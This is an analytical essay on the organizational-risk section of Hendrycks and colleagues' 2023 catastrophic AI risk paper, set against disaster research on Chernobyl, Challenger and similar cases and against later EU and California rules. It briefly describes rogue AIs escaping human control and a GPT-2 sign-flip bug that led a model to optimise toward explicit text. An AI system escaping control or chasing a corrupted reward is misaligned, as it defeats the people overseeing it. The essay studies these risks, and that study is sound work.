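# Organizational risks as a source of AI catastrophe in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023)

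## What disaster research had found before 2023

In June 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper sorts the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four groups: malicious use, in which people set out to do harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to cut corners; organizational risks; and rogue AIs, which escape human control. The organizational group covers accidents, leaks and weak safety practices at AI developers (the companies and other bodies that train advanced AI systems), where nobody intends harm.

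Hendrycks and colleagues drew heavily on research into industrial and military disasters for their discussion of organizational risks. They rely on the Three Mile Island, Sverdlovsk, Challenger and Chernobyl disasters. Researchers disagreed about why such disasters happened and whether better management could have prevented them. In two of the four, the cause is less certain than the 2023 paper suggests.

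### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

Part of the reactor core at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted on March 28, 1979. The accident began when operators trying to clear a blocked water filter let a little water into an air line. Eleven hours later, at about four in the morning, the pumps that fed the steam generators shut off. The reactor stopped its chain reaction as designed, but the core kept giving off heat. Emergency pumps started but could deliver no water, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed, perhaps since a test two days before. A yellow maintenance tag covered the position lights for one valve. Nobody knows why the operator missed the lights for the other.

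Hendrycks and colleagues use the tag to show how a trivial detail can matter in a complex system, but it caused little of the damage. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes, and President Carter's commission judged that the delay had mainly added to the confusion. The worse fault was a relief valve that had opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so coolant poured out of the reactor circuit. The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on the control panel went dark, but the light showed only whether the valve's electrical control had power. Meanwhile, steam forming in the circuit pushed up the water level in one tank while the pressure fell, a combination that neither their training nor their procedures covered. The operators feared that the system held too much water, so they turned off the emergency cooling. At six o'clock, someone arriving for the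 next shift noticed the high temperatures and closed a backup valve. Roughly half of the fuel had melted by eight, but very little radiation escaped.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for the president's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, built a general theory on that case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot make out at the time. It is tightly coupled when a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in, because the process runs continuously and leaves no slack. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex,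 but a mistake in one department seldom does serious damage to another. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

Perrow also thought the usual remedies conflict. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, whereas tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and no organization can fully have both. Adding safety devices also creates more interactions among a system's parts. He concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth keeping.

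The events of that morning also support a less fatalistic reading. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that for years the operators had worked around minor faults informally instead of reporting or analyzing them. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Managers could have changed that, and the operators might have caught the stuck valve sooner if a lit alarm had been unusual.

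### Sverdlovsk: a leak without an agreed cause

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores drifted out of a Soviet military microbiology facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Independent scientists did not get permission to investigate in the city until 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list the Russian government used to compensate relatives. The team mapped the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces it could establish, and 60 of them fell in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometers from the facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 but rarely did so during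 the rest of the month.

The team documented 66 deaths and estimated that the escaped spores had weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. They wrote that the cause of the release "remains to be learned". In most later accounts, including *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet bioweapons program, popularized this account in a 1999 memoir, but CBS News reported that the Russian military has never given details. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they write that investigations revealed a procedural failure and poor maintenance, an explanation that is plausible but has little support.

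If the filter story is true, Perrow's theory adds little to the explanation, because a single omission opened a path to the outside air without any hidden interaction. The secrecy afterwards was a separate organizational failure. The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that doctors who understood the outbreak might have saved more lives.

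### Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture

The evidence on Chernobyl was better, but the official explanation still changed. Reactor 4 of the power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986, during a test of a safety feature. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The grid controller in Kyiv had asked for a delay of several hours, so the test was left to a night shift that had not prepared for it. Reactor power dropped far below the planned level. To maintain power, the operators withdrew nearly all of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. They had also disabled several protective systems. Soon after they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

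In August 1986, Soviet delegates told a meeting in Vienna that the operators at Chernobyl had broken the rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this in its report that year, though some of the acts the report called violations had not broken any rule. In 1992 the panel published a revised account that put much more weight on the reactor's design. This type of reactor gained power when its cooling water turned to steam. Its control rods also had graphite sections that briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods entered, so pressing the shutdown button may have set off the explosion. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had observed the rod effect in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

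The panel still placed some blame on the operators. But the change in its account matters for anyone who uses Chernobyl as a lesson, because a careless crew and a known flaw that nobody fixed call for different remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a test "mishandled by an inadequately prepared night shift crew", which is closer to the 1986 account, although they mention the design flaws later in the paper.

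The same panel introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report and in 1991 defined it, roughly, as the attitudes and characteristics of an organization and its members that ensure safety matters get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. These include the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people treat danger when no rule forces them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that members of such an organization see safety as a goal of their work rather than a constraint on it, and can raise a concern without fear of retaliation. One weakness of the concept is that investigators tend to diagnose a poor safety culture after an accident, when almost any earlier lapse looks like a symptom. It is a good guide to what to look for in an organization, but it is much less reliable for predicting which one will fail next.

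### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied why some organizations ran dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They spent time with American air traffic controllers, with the staff of an electric utility that ran a nuclear plant, and aboard Navy aircraft carriers. Serious accidents were rare on the carriers, although Perrow's theory suggests they would be likely. Jets take off and land within seconds of one another on a moving deck full of fuel and explosives, and much of the crew is barely out of school and will soon leave.

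The researchers called these high reliability organizations and attributed their reliability to several practices. Crews trained constantly. Several people watched the same landing and talked to one another during it, so that they could correct each other's mistakes. Officers gave the orders in routine conditions, but when something went wrong the person closest to the problem could act, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. This partly answered Perrow's dilemma, because the same organization could switch between centralized and decentralized control. Leaders also rewarded people for reporting their own errors. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two later writers in this tradition, described the underlying attitude as a preoccupation with failure, in which people treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of a larger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend these practices to AI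 developers, along with studying near misses and regularly trying to foresee new hazards, but concede that they are not a complete solution.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of American control of nuclear weapons. He found a long run of near misses in military archives, although the record had seemed to favor the more optimistic school because no accidental detonation or accidental war had ever occurred. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear. The alarm spread to other airfields, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, which sent the crews of nuclear-armed interceptors running to their planes.

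Sagan's most damaging example concerned redundancy, which the Berkeley group had counted as a strength. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could check whether the station still existed if contact failed. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had gone off, the explosion might have looked to commanders like a Soviet strike on the radar, so the backup had created a way for the system to fail. Sagan also found that commands often explained incidents away or kept them from others who could have learned from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better than the Berkeley group's.

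In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte objected that Sagan had turned a set of field observations into a theory that La Porte's Berkeley group had never put forward. The objection has some force, but it also limits what one can conclude from the group's work. The researchers showed that certain organizations behaved in certain ways and had few accidents, but not that another organization would become equally safe by copying them. Sagan's archival evidence didn't settle the matter either, because a long list of near misses without a disaster can be read as luck or as a sign that the system catches its errors. Both schools predict that an organization that hides its small failures will do worse.

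### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. The seals were rubber rings called O-rings, which stiffened in the cold.

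Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had seen the danger the day before. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. That evening they held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and Thiokol recommended in writing against any launch below 53 degrees. The Marshall managers challenged the data. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and the company's managers returned with a recommendation to launch, which their engineers still opposed. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, had first sided with the engineers but, according to the Online Ethics Center, reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own company. The officials with the final say never heard about the dispute. According to the Presidential Commission, they also did not know that a formal launch constraint applied to the seals, or that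 the booster project manager at Marshall had waived it for six flights in a row.

The Presidential Commission found that the problem with the booster joint went back more than eight years before the Challenger accident. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint bent open where the designers had expected it to close, and a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. A 1978 memo warned of "catastrophic failure", and the commission could find no reply to a second memo, sent in 1979. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the main O-rings. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings, yet the damage did not appear in the top-level readiness review for the next flight. As more flights came back with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered "acceptable". Before the accident, management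 never grounded the shuttle to fix the joint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A breach of safety norms comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed yet. Vaughan found that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and had mostly followed NASA's rules, contrary to the popular account in which they knowingly gambled with other people's lives. Each flight that survived some O-ring erosion became evidence that erosion was survivable. The division of work between offices and companies also contributed, because few people ever saw the whole record.

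Production pressure, meaning pressure to meet a schedule or an output target, set the direction of this process. The launch had already been delayed several times. According to Barkett and colleagues' summary of the research, this pressure had gradually reversed the burden of proof: engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by January 1986 those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Lund told the commission that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work. They could not prove it because there had been so few cold launches.

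Vaughan's explanation is hard to reconcile with Perrow's. If the hazard was documented from 1977, the accident did not come from an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that people knew of the hazards before Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Challenger and similar disasters, but did not act for social, political and economic reasons. Perrow came to a similar view of some of these cases, writing in the 1990s that Chernobyl and Challenger were not normal accidents in his sense and blaming leaders who had not tried very hard. Of the four disasters in the 2023 paper, then, only Three Mile Island clearly illustrates the theory that the paper cites to show that accidents are inevitable.

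These case studies are limited as evidence because researchers mostly chose them after something had gone wrong, and rarely studied organizations that tolerated small breaches for decades without harm. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, from oil and gas to health care, that found signs of normalized deviance in every industry it covered, but they say their own cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in disaster.

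A few writers had applied these ideas to AI before 2023. Matthijs Maas used Perrow's theory in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew on high reliability research in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2019). Hendrycks and Mazeika had themselves presented safety culture and other concepts from hazard analysis to AI researchers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022).

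## The 2023 argument that accidents at AI developers could become catastrophes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in five steps, mixed with history and advice, that an accident at an AI developer could become a catastrophe:

1. Serious accidents happen even when nobody intends harm and no rival is pressing. The evidence is Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Sverdlovsk.
2. AI is harder to make safe than the technologies in those disasters. Engineers build reactors on well-established theory and test the parts to extremes, whereas AI developers cannot fully explain how their own models work and follow looser industry standards.
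3. Developers may learn of a danger late, because new abilities appear suddenly and flaws can stay hidden for years.
4. An AI accident can spread far beyond the organization that caused it, because anyone who obtains a model can copy it.
5. Since no organization can rule out accidents, developers should concentrate on stopping them from growing into catastrophes. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants show that a well-run organization can do this.

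The evidence for the third step is mixed. To show that abilities can appear suddenly, the paper mostly cites experts who misjudged technical progress. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and four years later he was overseeing the first reactor. Language models have also gained skills that nobody deliberately taught them, such as reasoning in several steps. None of these cases was an accident, though they are a reason to expect surprises from AI.

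The evidence on hidden flaws is more relevant. The harms of lead, asbestos and thalidomide all took years to discover. The paper's AI example is KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers looking for weaknesses in KataGo found one that let amateur players beat it consistently, even though it had played well in ordinary games. A developer that tests a model only in expected situations could miss a dangerous fault in the same way.

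Hendrycks and colleagues add that most AI researchers do not know how to reduce the overall risk. Developers commonly train a model further to match users' preferences, which makes it less likely to write abusive text. But users also prefer a clever assistant, so the same training improves its planning and coding, and a more capable model can do more damage. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as safety work, or otherwise overstating a commitment to safety.

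### A sign error at OpenAI

The paper describes three ways an AI accident could begin: a bug in training, a leak or theft of a model, and research that deliberately makes a model dangerous to study it. Its example of a bug comes from OpenAI. According to the 2023 paper, researchers there were training a system to give helpful, uplifting responses and flipped the sign of its reward while cleaning up code. Overnight, the system began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text.

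The original account is by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The team was teaching GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Paid labelers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. From these choices the team trained a second model, which gave any continuation *y* of a passage *x* a score *r*. They then adjusted GPT-2 to earn high scores. A model that chases the score alone drifts into incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

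*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *π* is the probability that the adjusted model assigns to the continuation, *ρ* is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty grows as the adjusted model's output moves further from natural language.

The bug flipped the sign of the reward. If all of *R* changes sign, the model gains by writing low-scoring text and also gains by straying from natural language, so it produces gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty formula, but their description makes sense only if the two flips canceled out in the penalty and left this:

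*R*(*x*, *y*) = −*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Training now rewarded the model for the worst-scoring text that still read like normal English. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a training run that had gone wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker halt the production line.

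The retelling gets the main event right but changes some details. The task was to continue stories, not to give helpful responses. Neither the research paper nor OpenAI's blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), mentions hate-filled text. The 2023 version also leaves out the penalty, which is the most instructive part. The bug reversed only the model's training goal and left its English fluent, so it was harder to notice than a bug that produces gibberish.

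The damage was trivial, since the model wrote passages about a sentence long and the researchers report no harm to anyone. The 2023 paper's section on malicious use describes a more worrying example. In 2022, researchers deliberately changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These were only designs, but a sign error in such a system's reward could cause the same change by accident.

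### Leaks, theft and deliberately dangerous models

A leak is serious because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, has the model. The developer cannot recall or repair the copies. Theft has the same result, though it fits the category less neatly because the thief intends harm. The organizational failure in that case is weak security.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the third route gain-of-function research, a term from virology, where scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to learn what it could do. AI researchers might train a model to be harmful to assess the risk, and find that it is much more dangerous than they expected. Hendrycks and colleagues give no example of such a project going wrong. They accept that the research can be useful, but say it may be prudent only with strict safety procedures and oversight. This route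 can also combine with leaks, since a leak would be especially bad if researchers had made the model dangerous for study.

### The outvoted chief risk officer

The paper includes a short fictional story about how a developer with a weak safety culture might fail. An AI company is deciding whether to train a new model. Its chief risk officer warns that the previous model showed worrying hacking skills and that the safeguards will not be enough for a much stronger one. The other executives are unconcerned. One says that competitors do far less, and another says that the safeguards will improve before release. The officer, whom the company hired only to comply with regulation, reluctantly signs off.

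A few months after the release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone before. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no fundamental changes. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive replies that the last warning "turned out to be fine". The officer resigns but has signed an agreement not to criticize the company, so the public hears nothing. A more agreeable successor approves the plan. A month after the next release, news emerges that terrorists have used the model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

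The chief executive's reasoning is a case of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The story also shows how little a formal review can achieve. Barkett and colleagues argue that a developer can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the drift happens through those processes. In the story, the company always gets the risk officer's signature, but the signature stops meaning that the officer thinks the plan is safe.

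### Accidents and cascades in numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues do not put probabilities on their argument, so the numbers here are invented and only illustrate its structure. Suppose there are ten AI developers, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and that accidents are independent. Over ten years, the probability of at least one serious accident is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If 1% of serious accidents cascade into a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe over the same period is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%.

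| Invented assumptions, over ten years | At least one serious accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, 1% yearly accident chance, 1% of accidents cascade | 63% | 1.0% |
| The same, but a 0.5% yearly accident chance | 39% | 0.5% |
| The same as the first row, but 10% of accidents cascade | 63% | 9.5% |
| The same as the first row, but twenty developers | 87% | 2.0% |

According to the first three steps of the argument, the yearly chance of an accident is higher for AI than for better-understood technologies, and no developer can bring it to zero. The fourth step is that copying could make the share of accidents that cascade much larger than in other industries. The fifth is that developers should reduce this share, though the practices of high reliability organizations should also reduce the number of accidents. No single organization controls the number of developers.

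The independence assumption is doubtful because developers use similar methods and may share a hidden flaw. The proportion of accidents that cascade would probably also grow as models become more capable.

Even so, the calculation shows that the paper's own standard is demanding. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, to a negligible level such as 0.001% per century. Ten developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, would have about ten such accidents in a century. The standard would then allow no more than about one accident in a million to become an existential catastrophe. It is hard to see how anyone could show that containment was that reliable, so preventing accidents matters more than the fifth step suggests.

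### Whether Challenger happened without competition

The first step of the argument relies heavily on the Challenger disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues say it happened without competitive pressure, because the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by January 1986. But the House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), found that NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year had created pressure throughout the agency that "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee assigned part of the blame to Congress and the administration, whose policies had called for "internationally competitive flight costs". It also said that NASA had been trying to turn itself from a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation".

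The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that NASA's customers had booked launches and expected them on time. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency, yet it scheduled 15 for 1986. Many contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger launch, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen on another shuttle less than five minutes before its planned liftoff.

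Challenger therefore does not show that disasters happen without competition. The best reply is that most of this pressure would have existed without a rival. NASA had promised from the start that the shuttle would make spaceflight "routine and economical", and the commission found that the agency had not matched the flight rate to its staff and resources. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this explanation later in their paper, when they blame a culture of keeping up the pace of launches. Pressure was not the whole explanation, however. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior managers, who had information about the faulty joint and did not act decisively.

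Sverdlovsk, another of the paper's examples, supports the claim poorly because the Soviet weapons facility there was part of the Cold War military rivalry. Chernobyl supports it better because the power station had no competitor. The test there was left to an unprepared night shift after the grid's need for electricity delayed it. Ending the AI race would remove one source of production pressure, but developers would still have customers and deadlines, so the first step of the argument holds in a weaker form.

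### Why the 737 MAX and Bhopal appear under the AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss some of the industrial accidents that look most like organizational failures in a different part of the paper, as examples of competition undercutting safety. Boeing was hurrying to match its rival Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, and inadequate testing and pilot training led to two crashes that killed 346 people. In the Bhopal disaster of 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India and killed thousands of people after the company, whose profits were falling, had cut spending on maintenance and staff training. Yet they also attribute Sverdlovsk to poor maintenance, and they count it as an organizational accident.

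The inconsistency matters because the paper presents its four categories as "proximate causes", the causes closest to the harm. These are intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs. By that standard, both Bhopal and the 737 MAX were accidents, and competition was a more distant cause.

One defense of the paper is that it also describes the categories as "risk sources that warrant intervention", which allows a single disaster to belong to two of them. Regulation that binds every company would ease the competitive pressure, while better maintenance and training would address the organization, and either might have prevented Bhopal. This is a reasonable way to organize remedies, but nobody can add up the four risks or compare their sizes without counting some disasters twice.

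Published criticism has mostly concerned classifications of AI risk in general rather than this one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists the four-way division among many others and calls the categories in this literature "fairly subjective". Chin prefers to describe each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human or an AI caused it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment (an AI system itself behaving in unintended ways) and systemic effects, with no organizational category. It concedes that many real risks combine several causes or are hard to classify. Under that scheme the OpenAI bug would probably count as misalignment, while an accidental leak would not clearly fit any category.

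*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps organizational risks as one of four pathways, with autonomous AI, misuse and competition, but does not treat them as mutually exclusive or independent. That seems the most sensible approach. The organizational category overlaps with the others, but it identifies failures that a developer's managers can correct without a treaty or a scientific breakthrough.

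Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider organizational risk the gravest category. They think that if humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason is that governments and companies did not agree to end their AI races. But their appendix says that some of the more mundane sources of risk may be as severe as the dramatic ones.

### From a local accident to a global catastrophe

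The largest gap in the argument is that the accidents it cites were much smaller than the catastrophes it warns about. The Challenger and Sverdlovsk disasters together caused fewer than a hundred known deaths. Chernobyl contaminated large parts of Europe but did not threaten civilization. Chin defines a catastrophe as at least several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and observes that writers on AI risk seldom explain step by step how today's systems could lead to one.

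An accident at one developer would have that effect only if several other things were also true. The model would need abilities that could cause mass harm, and it would have to escape, or already be in wide use, before anyone noticed the problem. Someone would have to misuse it, or the model would have to act destructively. The defenses of governments and other institutions would also have to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point in symbols, with the organization's vulnerability as only one of four factors in the organizational pathway and the other three appearing in every pathway. The story of the chief risk officer also depends on outsiders, because terrorists do the damage. It ends with stolen secrets, before anyone has died.

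Hendrycks and colleagues partly fill this gap in their closing discussion, which describes how the four categories of risk can worsen one another. In one example, an AI race leads a company to save money on information security, and a model leaks to someone with bad intentions. In another, competition and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake gains in capability for gains in safety. Models improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and adds to the competitive pressure, until a company releases a powerful system that nobody can control. In both examples, competition contributes to an organizational failure, which then leads to harm through malicious use or a rogue AI. The share of accidents that cascade therefore depends on conditions outside the developer as well as on its own precautions.

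The best reply to the objection about scale is that earlier disasters had physical limits that software lacks. A reactor contains a fixed amount of fuel, and anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Models are easy to copy, although running the copies takes computing power, and thousands of organizations may use the same model, so one flaw could affect them all at once. The escape of a contagious virus would be a closer comparison than Sverdlovsk. The lack of physical limits makes a global accident possible in principle, but does not show how likely one is.

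The paper's section on organizational risks has one example of a project that appeared to endanger the whole world. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, thought the calculation was probably wrong but remained deeply concerned. His team was still debating it on the day of the test.

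## The ten safeguards proposed in 2023 and what became of them

In 2023, AI developers mostly checked their own work, as did the scientists who debated whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Several of the ten safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would bring in outsiders to check it. The recommendations were addressed to companies, but the European Union and California have since made parts of them law.

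The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice released on July 10, 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirements have been binding since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its unit that evaluates models had only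 36 staff in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the Office's AI safety unit.

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Violations carry civil penalties.

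The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of what companies do in practice. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades rest mostly on what companies choose to disclose, which the institute cannot verify.

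### Evidence before action

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to commission outside red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, before deciding whether to release it. Outsiders may notice dangers that a company's own staff have overlooked. But a model isn't proven safe just because a red team finds nothing, so they also want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Before training begins, a developer would have to justify its plan with predictions of what the model will be able to do, arrangements for monitoring and security, and evidence that the company makes sound decisions. This would spare engineers from having to prove that a system is unsafe, as the Challenger engineers had to do for the launch.

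Staged release limits the harm from faults that testing missed. The developer widens access gradually and fixes problems while few people are exposed. It could also delay training or releasing stronger models until the current ones have proved safe over time.

The EU code comes closest to requiring affirmative evidence. A company that signs it may continue developing, selling or using a model only after judging the risks acceptable, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. By the time the model goes on sale, the company must normally give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the conditions that would invalidate it. The full assessment is due before the model reaches the market, not before training, although the code requires lighter tests along the way. A dangerous model could therefore exist, and its weights could leak, before anyone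 outside the company had read the justification. SB 53 requires disclosure before release but does not require anyone's approval.

Affirmative evidence is useful only if a company stops when the evidence is missing. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An executive in the 2023 paper's story of the outvoted risk officer makes a similar argument, saying that rivals do far less.

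Outside testing is more common, but it is seldom fully independent. The code requires independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. According to the institute's index, almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

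Testing a model also reveals little about the company that runs it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine the whole organization, including its security and the way it makes safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the peak of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system.
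- Level 2 would give auditors more confidential information and a view of risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take progressively less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a developer can change a model within days of an audit. Level 1 therefore falls short of the assurance a skeptical outsider would want, and even level 2 would not rule out the possibility that a company had deliberately misled its auditors.

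Staged release has a clearer recent example in Anthropic's Mythos model, which in early 2026 could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance. In June, the public got access to Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The EU code lists gradual access as an example of a safeguard, but it does not require developers to wait until current models have proved trustworthy before training the next.

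### Who makes the decision

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to have a chief risk officer, a senior executive who assesses and manages an organization's risks. The post is common in finance and medicine. They also want an internal audit team to check whether risk management works and to report directly to the board, so that executives can't filter the findings.

The risk officer would review any decision to train a model or expand its use, so that the decision did not depend on the chief executive's whims. The company would also make clear who was ultimately accountable. Finally, it would write response plans that assigned roles and steps for a cyberattack or a model that behaves destructively, so that staff did not have to improvise.

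The paper proposes a review rather than a veto, which would be stronger. In the paper's own story, the company's risk officer reviews the plan, objects and signs anyway. The audit team's direct line to the board is probably the more valuable protection, because the team can report bad news without going through the chief executive.

The European Commission's code includes a similar structure. A board committee or independent body oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and cannot also run research or products. A head of internal audit or someone similar reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. A company with this structure counts as meeting the code's rule on responsibilities, but other structures can also satisfy it.

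Few developers had clear lines of authority by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, because it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without leadership's agreement. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers found that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions and that xAI had not defined who decides. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and has committed to outside reviews, but one criticism was that it still had no independent audit.

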